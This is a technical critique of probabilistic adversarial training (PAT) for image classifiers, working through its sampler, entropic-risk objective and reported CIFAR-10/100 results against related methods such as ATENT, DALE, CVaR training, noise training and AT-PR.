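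The factor $M$ is unknown, but it is the same for every sample from one photograph. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights therefore removes it. For $B$ samples with losses $f_1, \dots, f_B$, the self-normalised weights are

$$\hat w_i = \frac{e^{-c_2 f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{-c_2 f_j}},$$

which is a softmax of $-c_2$ times the losses. With the published value $c_2 = 0.42$, two samples with losses of 0.1 and 5.1 get weights of 0.89 and 0.11.

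Theorem 5 of the PAT paper proves that as $B$ grows, the weighted gradient converges to the average gradient under $p_{\text{dis}}$. With exact weights, PAT therefore has the same gradient as noise training in the limit, despite its adversarial sampling. Zhang and colleagues describe the weights as a penalty on extreme adversarial examples and credit that penalty with improving probabilistic robustness. But if $p_{\text{adv}}$ makes an image 67 times as likely as it would otherwise be, and the weight divides its influence by 67, the image counts as much as it does in noise training.

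Sampling from $p_{\text{adv}}$ could still be worthwhile if it gave a more precise estimate from fewer samples. Suppose 1% of noisy copies have a loss of 10 and the rest have almost none. A hundred noisy copies would contain one error on average, so the estimated contribution of errors would typically be off by about 100%. A hundred exact samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$ would contain about 40 errors, which would reduce the relative error to about 20%. However, PAT takes 100 gradient steps to produce each sample. With the same amount of computation, noise training could use about 10,000 noisy copies and reduce the relative error to 10%.

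### One sample per image

Drawing many adversarial samples for every photograph would be too slow, so the practical version of PAT draws one for each photograph in a batch and normalises the weights across the batch. $M$ then no longer cancels, because it differs between photographs. The correct weight for photograph $i$ would be $M_i e^{-c_2 f_i}$.

Leaving out $M_i$ but keeping $c_2 = 0.42$ would give the hardest photographs very little weight in training. A photograph with a loss of 10 on every noisy copy would get only 1.5% of the weight of one with zero loss. Zhang and colleagues call this "catastrophic weight collapse". They avoid it by replacing $c_2$ with $\beta = 0.001$ in the weights, but not in the sampler.

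The full algorithm repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Take 256 training photographs with their labels. For each one, start from an image of uniformly random static.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every brightness value, and clip the values to the range 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of $c_1 \lVert x - x_{\text{ori}} \rVert_2^2 - c_2 f(x, y_{\text{ori}})$ with respect to the image, with $c_1 = 0.3$ and $c_2 = 0.42$. Clip each component to between −1 and 1.
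4. Subtract 0.3 times this gradient from the image, and clip the brightness values again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 100 rounds.
6. Compute the loss $f_i$ of each finished image on its true label, and take the softmax of $-0.001 f_i$ across the batch as the sample weights.
7. Adjust the network to lower the weighted sum of the losses, treating the weights as constants.

PAT uses 100 attack steps, compared with ten for the rival methods in the same experiments. One pass through CIFAR-10 with PAT takes about seven minutes on a single high-end graphics card, so a full run of 100 passes takes nearly 12 hours. Zhang and colleagues list this training time as the method's main limitation.

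### Entropic risk

Changing $c_2$ to $\beta$ in the weights looks like a technical adjustment, but it changes what the network learns to minimise. Sampling from $p_{\text{adv}}$ multiplies the density of each noisy copy by $e^{c_2 f}$, and the new weights multiply it by only $e^{-\beta f}$. What remains is a tilted distribution,

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p_{\text{dis}}(x)\, e^{\lambda f(x,\, y_{\text{ori}})}, \qquad \lambda = c_2 - \beta = 0.419.$$

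The average gradient under this distribution is the gradient of the entropic risk,

$$R_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{dis}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda f(x,\, y_{\text{ori}})}\right].$$

We can check this by differentiating the logarithm, which gives the average of $e^{\lambda f} \nabla_\theta f$ divided by the average of $e^{\lambda f}$. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) describes entropic risk as a standard measure in mathematical finance that gives exponentially more weight to large losses.

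When $\lambda$ is small, the entropic risk is approximately the mean loss plus $\lambda/2$ times its variance. As $\lambda$ grows, the largest losses dominate the exponential average and the risk approaches the maximum. It never falls along the way, because its derivative is $\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda \| p_{\text{dis}})/\lambda^2$, which can't be negative. In the example where 1% of noisy copies have a loss of 10 and the rest have none, it rises like this:

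| $\lambda$ | Entropic risk | Share of $p_\lambda$ on misclassified copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 2.7% |
| 0.419 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 1 | 5.40 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 9.54 | nearly 100% |
| No limit (maximum) | 10 | 100% |

Setting $\beta = c_2$ gives $\lambda = 0$, the noise-training end of the range, while $\beta = 0$ weights every sample equally, which is unweighted adversarial training on samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$. The published $\beta$ is much closer to zero than to $c_2$. Two samples whose losses differ by 5 then get weights that differ by about 0.5%, compared with a factor of eight for $\beta = c_2$.

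Corollary 9 of the PAT paper states that, as the batch grows, the update follows the gradient of the entropic risk, averaged over training photographs that are slightly reweighted so that vulnerable ones count for less. Zhang and colleagues expect this to protect against overfitting to outliers and mislabelled images. At $\beta = 0.001$ the protection must be very weak, because even if losses reach 20, no photograph's relative weight can fall below 98%.

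Zhang and colleagues also prove that the entropic risk gives a lower bound on PR, which simplifies in the same way as the bound from the mean loss, to $\mathrm{PR} \geq 1 - R_\lambda / \ln 2$. In the example above, the mean loss ($\lambda = 0$) guarantees a PR of at least 85.6%, but at $\lambda = 0.419$ the bound guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that $\lambda = 0$ gives the tightest bound in the family.

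That is true only because they use the entropic risk as a stand-in for the mean. Applying Markov's inequality to $e^{\lambda f} - 1$ instead gives

$$1 - \mathrm{PR} \;\leq\; \frac{e^{\lambda R_\lambda} - 1}{2^\lambda - 1},$$

which can be much tighter. If every noisy copy has a loss of 0.5, the mean guarantees a PR of only 27.9%, while this bound guarantees 97.9% at $\lambda = 20$. At PAT's $\lambda$ of 0.419 the guarantee is 30.8%, so the published setting gains little from it.

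### What the published settings do

The theory assumes that the sampler draws exactly from $p_{\text{adv}}$. With the published settings, it doesn't come close to doing so. The paper doesn't link to code, so the calculations below use the pseudocode and settings in its appendix. An implementation that scaled the images or the noise differently would change the results.

Taken literally, $c_1 = 0.3$ makes $p_{\text{dis}}$ a Gaussian with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 1.29, for each brightness value. But the brightness range is only 1 wide, so after truncation the distribution is almost uniform. Its samples would look like static, with only a very faint trace of the horse. A pixel with an original brightness of 0.9 would be only about 0.04 brighter in the samples, on average, than one with an original brightness of 0.1. For comparison, the paper's tests of PR use noise scales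 from 0.1 to 0.2. If those are standard deviations, they correspond to $c_1$ between 12.5 and 50.

The sampler doesn't produce this static, because its noise is far too small for its step size. With a gradient step of 0.3, Langevin dynamics at temperature 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 per step. PAT uses 0.001, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.0000017. Zhang and colleagues write that this noise gives enough random exploration, but its standard deviation is only a quarter of one brightness step on the scale from 0 to 255.

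We can follow the walk directly. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the current image and the original. As long as clipping plays no part, each round changes it to

$$\delta_{t+1} = 0.82\,(\delta_t + 0.001\, z_t) + 0.126\, \nabla_x f,$$

where $z_t$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The pull towards the original removes 18% of the difference each round, and the loss gradient pushes the image away again. If the gradient is roughly constant, the two balance at

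$$\delta \approx \frac{c_2}{2 c_1} \nabla_x f = 0.7\, \nabla_x f,$$

and samples scatter around that point with a standard deviation of only 0.0014 per brightness value. This is about 900 times narrower than the stated Gaussian.

PAT's sampler is therefore almost a deterministic attack. If the loss gradient has an $L_2$ norm of 1, the attack moves the image by 0.7, while the random scatter totals only about 0.08 across all 3,072 values. The samples can vary much only through the random starting image, and only if the loss surface has several balance points where the walk can settle.

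Unlike PGD, PAT has no fixed budget. PGD usually pushes most brightness values to the edge of the allowed range, even for an image that the network classifies confidently. PAT barely changes such an image, because its loss gradient is close to zero. But PAT can move an image far where the gradient is large. In the linear horse-and-frog classifier, the gradient well beyond the decision boundary has a norm of 40. A walk there would settle at a distance of 28, half the diagonal of the pixel cube, unless the brightness limits stopped it sooner. The network can keep PAT's attacks small only by learning to have small loss gradients.

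This also shows what PAT really minimises. Cooling the sampler has the same effect as multiplying $c_1$ and $c_2$ by about 600,000, so the entropic risk is practically at its maximum end. For each photograph, the training objective is close to

$$\max_x \left[ f(x, y_{\text{ori}}) - \frac{c_1}{c_2} \lVert x - x_{\text{ori}} \rVert_2^2 \right],$$

although the walk may find only a local maximum. Where the loss is roughly linear, this equals $f(x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{ori}}) + 0.35\, \lVert \nabla_x f \rVert_2^2$, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared gradient. The entropic risk at $\lambda = 0.419$ with the stated Gaussian has almost exactly the same form for a linear loss, so the temperature wouldn't matter if losses really were linear. But a neural network's loss is nowhere near linear over a range that stretches from a photograph to static.

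Reweighting could not turn these samples back into ordinary noise. At the sampler's actual temperature, the exact weights would be proportional to $e^{-252{,}000 f}$. A difference in loss of 0.001 would change a weight by a factor of $e^{252}$, so one sample would have almost all the weight. Theorem 5 is correct, but it describes a different procedure from the one in the experiments.

### Earlier objectives between the average and the worst case

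Researchers had been looking for a middle ground between noise training and adversarial training for years. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, a paper from 2021, used the $q$-norm of the loss,

$$\left( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[f(x, y_{\text{ori}})^q\big] \right)^{1/q},$$

where $p$ is any distribution of perturbed images. At $q = 1$ this is the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. They argue that both extremes fail for Gaussian noise. Random samples are rarely good adversarial examples, while the worst case means little because Gaussian noise can reach any image at all.

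Estimating the $q$-norm from random copies works badly for large $q$, because a few rare, high losses dominate the norm. Rice and colleagues therefore sample from a density proportional to $f^t p$ and raise $t$ steadily from 0 to $q$. The geometric mean of the losses along the way converges to the $q$-norm. This works well for measuring robustness, but it needs many network evaluations, so training with it takes a lot of compute.

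Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, chose an objective that is easier to interpret. They set a tolerance $\rho$ and ignore the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. With $\rho = 0.01$, for example, the aim is to keep the loss low on 99% of perturbed copies. The exact version is hard to optimise, so they replace it with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$:

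$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_\alpha \left( \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\max(f(x, y_{\text{ori}}) - \alpha,\, 0)\big] \right).$$

The algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts the threshold $\alpha$ until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and trains the network only on those losses. It never runs an attack, so it can't train on errors that random sampling doesn't find.

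Robey and colleagues also show why ignoring a few perturbations is appealing. They study a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an $L_2$ ball. They prove that requiring robustness to every perturbation lowers accuracy by a fixed amount, while requiring robustness to all except a fraction $\rho$ lowers it by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. But if a classifier can meet this weaker standard and stay nearly as accurate as the best ordinary one, meeting it may do little to stop an attacker.

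*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) also uses the entropic risk, but applies it across the examples in a dataset. A positive $\lambda$ makes training concentrate on the examples with the highest losses, while a negative $\lambda$ suppresses outliers. Robey and colleagues then wrote the risk as an average over perturbations of each image, exactly as in $R_\lambda$, four years before PAT. They rejected it because its gradient becomes unstable for large $\lambda$, and because it isn't clear how any given $\lambda$ relates to robustness. PAT doesn't solve the second problem, since its theory doesn't explain why $c_2$ should be 0.42.

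These objectives can give similar values in one case and very different ones in another. Suppose again that 1% of noisy copies are misclassified and the rest have no loss:

| Objective | Errors have a loss of 10 | Errors have a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $q$-norm with $q = 2$ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Entropic risk with $\lambda = 0.419$ | 1.2 | 9.1 |
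| Maximum | 10 | 20 |

Doubling the loss on the errors doubles every value except the entropic risk, which rises more than sevenfold. Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite for PAT, that it reduces the influence of extreme examples. It does so only relative to $\lambda = 0.42$, and the difference is small.

### The two closest forerunners

Robey and Chamon had already trained networks on samples from a Langevin method in 2021. Their algorithm, DALE, uses a density proportional to the loss itself, so a perturbation with twice the loss is twice as likely. The optimal density, which is hard to sample from, is proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold, and is zero below that threshold. With exact samples, DALE's average gradient for each image would point in the same direction as the gradient of the $q$-norm at $q = 2$, because weighting $\nabla_\theta f$ by $f$ gives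 half the gradient of $f^2$.

DALE also looks for the most robust network whose average loss on unaltered images stays below a chosen limit. If that loss is above the limit, the algorithm gives it more weight, then lowers the weight again once the network meets the limit. PAT trains only on altered images and has no comparable way to control accuracy on unaltered ones.

ATENT, a method Jagatap and colleagues introduced in 2020, is even closer to PAT. It trains on unweighted samples from the untargeted $p_{\text{adv}}$ with $c_2 = 1$. In their MNIST experiments against $L_2$ attacks, the noise setting corresponds to a temperature of about 0.000001, close to PAT's, so ATENT is also a nearly deterministic attack with a distance penalty. They note that without the noise, each update follows the gradient of the same kind of penalised maximum.

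PAT starts from static and uses only the final image to compute the loss. ATENT starts near the original photograph and averages the loss over the whole walk, with most of the weight on the latest steps. For $L_\infty$ attacks, Jagatap and colleagues found that a direct distance penalty failed to converge, because its gradient affects only the brightness value that has changed the most. They replaced the penalty with clipping, which makes the $L_\infty$ version of ATENT very similar to PGD with a little noise.

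### What PAT adds

PAT's most useful theoretical contribution is to describe more accurately what this kind of training minimises. Jagatap and colleagues state their objective as the average loss under $p_{\text{adv}}$. But changing the network also changes $p_{\text{adv}}$, and their update leaves out this dependence. Averaging $\nabla_\theta f$ over exact samples therefore gives the gradient of the entropic risk, not of their stated objective. This identity is a standard property of exponential averages, but Zhang and colleagues use it to work out the large-batch limit of a training method and connect that limit to PR. They cite the tail-risk work of Robey and colleagues, but not ATENT, DALE or the $q$-norm paper.

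They also claim that the KL objective "recovers" adversarial training, apart from a scaling factor. This is misleading for the exact objective, because the scaling factor cancels the attack and leaves noise training. The practical algorithm does resemble adversarial training, but only because $\beta$ is nearly zero, which the bound does not require.

As an algorithm, PAT adds little to ATENT apart from the sample weights. It lets the user choose $c_1$ and $c_2$ separately, but at such a low temperature only their ratio matters, and ATENT's distance penalty already controls that. Zhang and colleagues call the weights essential for maximising PR, and trained an unweighted version of PAT to measure their effect. With $\beta = 0.001$, the weighted and unweighted versions should produce almost identical networks, apart from random variation between training runs.

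## What the training experiments found

If adversarial examples come from the overlap of $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$, a classifier with less overlap should be more robust. Zhang and colleagues test this only indirectly, by measuring PR and accuracy under attack. They don't report the KL divergence or the average loss on noisy copies for any network they trained, so we can't tell how far PAT moved the two distributions apart. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, PAT raises PR a little at low noise and more at high noise, but the networks it produces are much easier to attack.

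### PAT compared with adversarial training

The experiments use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two networks, ResNet-18 and the wider, 50-layer WRN-50-2. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. To estimate PR, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each test image at each of four noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2. They don't say whether this noise was Gaussian, as in their theory, or uniform. To estimate worst-case robustness, they ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. They trained the main rival methods with ten-step attacks with the same budget.

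| Dataset and network | PR at noise 0.2, PGD training | PR at noise 0.2, PAT | Accuracy under PGD attack, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD attack, PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03% | 80.62% | 45.80% | 32.53% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.98% | 82.19% | 46.54% | 31.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90% | 59.78% | 22.48% | 17.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 58.99% | 67.12% | 24.04% | 17.26% |

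Both methods are far better than ordinary training, which gave the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 a PR of 16.36% at noise 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.00% under attack.

PAT had the highest PR of the nine training methods at every noise scale, on both datasets and with both networks, but some of its leads were tiny. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at noise 0.1, PAT scored 95.53% and the next best method 95.37%. Each figure is based on about 8,200 test images, so the choice of images alone could shift either one by 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per network, with no error bars or repeated training runs. At noise 0.2, PAT's lead over the next best method ranged from 0.26 points (CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2) to 3.54 points (CIFAR-100, ResNet-18).

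On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAT's worst-case robustness was 13 points lower than PGD training's, a loss of more than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues call this loss "nominal" and attribute it to PAT's sample weights, but their own experiments rule out that explanation. PAT's accuracy under PGD attack was 32.15% without the weights and 32.53% with them, and the difference was less than a point in the other three cases too. The loss must come from PAT's attack, or from some other part of the training procedure that both versions share.

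### Whether the weights raise PR

Removing the weights had a less consistent effect on PR at noise 0.2:

| Dataset and network | Without weights | With weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 80.62% | +0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.25% | 82.19% | +2.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.83% | 59.78% | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 63.98% | 67.12% | +3.14 |

At the published $\beta$, the weights within a batch are almost equal. Reordering the training images would change each update far more than the weights do. Such small differences seem unlikely to raise PR by three points, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weights are essential.

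The choice of test images can't easily explain the gap either, because it should shift each CIFAR-100 figure by only about 0.7 points. The most likely explanation is that two training runs of the same method can end up several points apart. PR was at least slightly higher with the weights for three of the four pairs of networks, but if the weights made no difference, chance alone would favor them in at least three of four pairs 5 times in 16. Training each version five times with different random seeds would probably settle the question.

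Zhang and colleagues also added the weights to two standard methods, one of which was adversarial training with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2, accuracy under PGD attack was 0.00% without the weights and 42.63% with them, and PR at noise 0.2 rose from 21.04% to 74.40%. Single-step training is known to collapse in some runs and not in others, so the weighted run probably just happened to avoid this collapse. In the other three cases, the weights lowered PR at noise 0.2.

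With PGD training, the other method, PR fell at all four noise scales on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and rose in the other three cases, although Zhang and colleagues report "consistent gains". The largest rise was on CIFAR-100 with WRN-50-2, from 58.99% to 62.21%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell in that case from 49.55% to 44.87%, which affects how PR should be interpreted.

### Images that were wrong from the start

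On CIFAR-100, the PAT-trained ResNet-18 labels only 53.54% of unaltered images correctly, yet its PR at noise 0.1 is 90.77%. Noise can't have made the network that much more accurate, so the PR figures almost certainly leave out every image the network misclassified without noise. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the PRBench comparison and shares two authors with the PAT paper, states this rule.

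The rule favours inaccurate networks, because a network that gets the difficult images wrong from the start is tested only on the easier ones. For example, on CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2 at noise 0.2, MART (a form of adversarial training that puts extra weight on misclassified images) had a PR of 81.93%, close to PAT's 82.19%. But MART classified only 69.87% of unaltered images correctly, against 78.26% for PAT.

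Multiplying PR by accuracy on unaltered images corrects for this. The product is the average probability that the network labels both a test image and a noisy copy of it correctly. By this measure, clean logit pairing (CLP) moves into first place at low noise. CLP trains on unaltered images and penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy.

| Dataset and network | Noise 0.1: PGD | Noise 0.1: CLP | Noise 0.1: PAT | Noise 0.2: PGD | Noise 0.2: CLP | Noise 0.2: PAT |
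|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78.1% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 63.2% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 73.1% | 76.3% | 75.1% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 25.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 45.6% | 48.1% | 46.1% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 33.5% |

CLP leads in all four cases at noise 0.1, and also at 0.12. At 0.15 CLP and PAT are close, and at 0.2 PAT leads all its rivals by 0.9 to 2.6 points. So PAT seems to have an advantage only under strong noise, and repeated runs would need to confirm it. The correction also removes most of the apparent benefit of adding the weights to PGD training. For example, on CIFAR-100 with WRN-50-2, the product at noise 0.2 falls from 29.2% to 27.9%.

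### Noise training, the missing comparison

Noise training is the direct way to maximise the KL bound, but none of the PAT experiments includes a noise-trained network. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which noise training raised PR but left networks with almost no worst-case robustness.

PRBench does include it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared more than 220 models on seven datasets, with architectures from a four-layer network to large vision transformers. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where PR is for uniform noise of the stated radius:

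| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | PR, radius 0.03 | PR, radius 0.1 | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.00% | 98.67% | 78.62% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 96.33% | 25 |

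Noise training directly optimizes the quantity that the KL bound recommends. It reduced the error rate at radius 0.03 from 2.36% to 0.88%, but AutoAttack still fooled the network on every image. This is the clearest evidence on the overlap prediction. Random errors became rarer without a measurable gain in worst-case robustness, because an attacker needs only a few misclassified points near each image.

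PGD training never uses random noise, but it reduced the error rate at radius 0.03 to 0.37%, less than half the rate after noise training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore say that PR comes "for free" with adversarial training.

CVaR training, the method of Robey and colleagues that trains on the worst fraction of random perturbations, did worse than plain noise training at both radii. It also took 20 times as long, because it draws 20 noisy copies of each image. Its accuracy of 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD suggested some worst-case robustness, but accuracy fell to zero when the attacker switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss. A robust network would be unlikely to lose all its accuracy after a change of loss, so the network's gradients probably gave PGD poor directions, as in the defences that researchers broke in 2018.

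### How much noise the networks trained with

Two features of the PRBench comparison make noise training look worse than it is.

The first is the size of the training noise, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept within a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, to match the limit on the PGD attack. Noise at a test radius of 0.1 is therefore more than three times as strong as any used to train the noise-trained network. PGD training has the same limit but uses the most harmful changes within it, which makes it much harder. The comparison shows which method works better on noise stronger than that used in training. Anyone who expected noise of radius 0.1 would normally train with noise of that strength.

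Results for networks trained with Gaussian noise suggest that this matters. The noise was still limited to a radius of 8/255, but PR at a uniform test radius of 0.1 was 92.14%, compared with 82.32% after training with uniform noise. If Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew the noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 and clipped it at the radius, it was about a quarter larger on average than the uniform noise. Against Gaussian test noise at scale 0.1, the Gaussian-trained network scored 83.42%, compared with 94.50% for PGD training.

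The second feature is the rule that leaves out misclassified images. PGD training lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 11 points, and the PR figures hide this completely. Multiplying by that accuracy again gives a different picture:

| Training | Uniform noise 0.03 | Uniform noise 0.1 | Uniform noise 0.12 | Gaussian noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 58.5% | 44.6% | 41.9% |
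| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 77.5% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% | 77.8% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% |

At the radius used in training, even the ordinary network beats PGD training by nine points. Under uniform noise, Gaussian-noise training is still ahead of PGD training at a radius of 0.1, and the two are level at 0.12, about four times the training radius. Under Gaussian noise at scale 0.1, PGD training is slightly ahead.

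The case for noise training is stronger still for a large pretrained network. With a pretrained vision transformer (ViT-Base), accuracy on unaltered images was 98.04% after uniform-noise training and 87.38% after PGD training. At a uniform radius of 0.1, the product was 90.7% for uniform-noise training, 85.5% for PGD training and 86.1% for ordinary training. Only PGD training gave any protection against AutoAttack, with 42.62% accuracy.

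Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassified from the start. They point out that the code of Robey and colleagues included these images, and argue that being "robustly wrong" is not a useful kind of robustness. That is a fair point, but they support it with another paper's principle that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0. Following that principle would mean keeping these images and scoring them 0, which gives exactly the product above.

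The reported figures for generalisation, the gap between performance on training images and on test images, seem to count misclassified images as failures. With PGD training, PR at radius 0.03 is reportedly 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. Since the test PR is given as 99.63%, this would put the training PR above 111%, which is impossible. If misclassified images count as failures, test PR is about 83.5% and training PR about 95%, which fits the reported gap. On this measure, noise training has a much smaller gap of 4.83 points, and CVaR has the smallest of all the methods, at 3.9.

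### Looking for the widest region of errors

Another method tries to get the benefits of both approaches by changing which adversarial example the network trains on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it as AT-PR in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, a paper at the ICCV conference. If we picture the loss around an image as a landscape, PGD looks for the tallest peak. Zhao, who also worked on AT-PR, argues that PR depends more on the widest one, because random noise is more likely to land there. The objective is

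$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \gamma,\; \mathrm{PR}(x + \delta,\, k) = 0} k \right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the attack budget, and $\mathrm{PR}(x+\delta, k) = 0$ means the network misclassifies everything within distance $k$ of the altered image $x + \delta$. The attacker wants the altered image with the largest such $k$.

No one can solve this exactly for a neural network, so AT-PR approximates it:

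1. Run PGD several times from different starting points, to find a set of candidate adversarial examples.
2. Search around each candidate for the decision boundary, to estimate how far the region of errors extends.
3. Train on the candidate with the most room around it.

The widest error region is an imperfect guide to PR, because the chance of a random error depends on the total probability of all the error regions, and many narrow ones can outweigh a single wide one. The tallest peak in the loss can also be the widest. With a straight decision boundary, the point with the highest loss within the budget is also the point furthest beyond the boundary, so AT-PR and PGD would select the same image.

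Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 38 models and report that their method improved PR more than worst-case adversarial training did. In PRBench the advantage is small. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with AT-PR had a PR of 99.68% at radius 0.03 and 97.01% at radius 0.1, compared with 99.63% and 96.59% for PGD training. It was more accurate on unaltered images (86.35% against 83.83%) and slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (44.01% against 46.34%). Each pass through the data took 160 seconds, more than five times as long as with PGD training.

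KL-PGD, a modified attack that takes less computation, did about as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues devised it as a diagnostic. It searches for the image change that most alters the network's predicted probabilities, instead of the one that most raises the loss on the true label. Training with it gave 87.55% accuracy on unaltered images, 44.77% under AutoAttack and a PR of 96.54% at radius 0.1, and took 27 seconds per pass. AT-PR's better balance in PRBench therefore doesn't show that wide error regions are what matters.

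AT-PR did less well in the PAT experiments, where its accuracy on unaltered images was lower than that of PGD training in all four cases. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 it scored 80.33%, six points below its PRBench result with the same architecture. The two sets of experiments used different training settings, including a sevenfold difference in weight decay, which discourages large weights. Because the same method's results can differ this much between evaluations, a lead of a point or less in either table is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

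### Whether PR needs its own training method

Based on PRBench, Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at PR, because strong adversarial training already raises it so much. PAT's results look like a counterexample, since PAT was designed for PR and beat every form of adversarial training in the PAT paper's tables.

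The training experiments are a weak test of the probabilistic account. PAT leads clearly only at the highest noise scale, and it uses 100 attack steps where its main rivals use ten. As run, it is also almost the same as plain adversarial training, so a gain from PAT is compatible with the idea that adversarial training is enough. PAT differs in its attack, which penalises squared $L_2$ distance and has no fixed budget, while the main rivals trained on $L_\infty$ changes of at most 8/255. The size of Gaussian noise is also naturally measured in $L_2$ distance, so PAT's attack may simply prepare a network better for that noise. To check, Zhang and colleagues would need to compare PAT with PGD training under an $L_2$ budget of similar size, or with ATENT, a very similar 2020 method.

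Noise training, which also targets PR, is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. The PRBench results favour it for someone who expects mild random noise and no attacker. At radius 0.03, it labels both the original and the noisy copy correctly 93% of the time, compared with 84% for PGD training, and it trains in a tenth of the time. Noise training is useless against an attacker, so adversarial training is the obvious choice for anyone who expects one.

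PAT does best under strong noise, but that case remains open. Neither set of experiments trains a network with random noise at scale 0.2 and then tests it at the same scale. Such a network would follow the KL bound more closely than PAT does, with a small fraction of the computation.

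## Random noise, worst-case attacks and the distance to the decision boundary

An older explanation of adversarial examples, which doesn't use probability densities, is that a classifier gets a slightly changed input wrong because a decision boundary lies close to the original. The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the decision changes, and an attacker must change the input by at least this distance to succeed. If the boundary is flat, the margin and the error rate under Gaussian noise can each be calculated from the other, so the margin and overlap accounts give the same information. If the boundary curves, the margin can be much larger or smaller than it would be for a flat boundary with the same error rate.

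### Flat boundaries

Take a classifier with two labels, and let the logit for "frog" minus the logit for "horse" be $w \cdot x + b$. For a correctly labelled horse photograph this is negative, and the $L_2$ margin is

$$r = -\frac{w \cdot x_{\text{ori}} + b}{\lVert w \rVert_2}.$$

Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the logit difference by $w \cdot \epsilon$, which is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w \rVert_2$. The label flips when this change reaches $r \lVert w \rVert_2$, so

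$$1 - \mathrm{PR} = \mathbb{P}\big(w \cdot \epsilon \geq r \lVert w \rVert_2\big) = \Phi(-r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $t$. Turning this around gives $r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{PR})$. Anyone who knows the noise scale and the PR can work out the margin, and vice versa.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has a margin of 0.5 and the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$ (ignoring the edges of the pixel cube). With 3,072 brightness values, the noise has a typical length of about 5.5, but the classifier gets only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million wrong, an error rate of $\Phi(-5)$. An attacker can cause an error with a change just over 0.5 long, about one-eleventh the length of the noise. The noise is long because it spreads over 3,072 directions, but only one of them matters here, and in that direction the noise typically moves the photograph by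 0.1.

If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had this margin, testing 100 noisy copies of each would produce no errors about 75% of the time. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget slightly above 0.5 would fool the classifier on every image.

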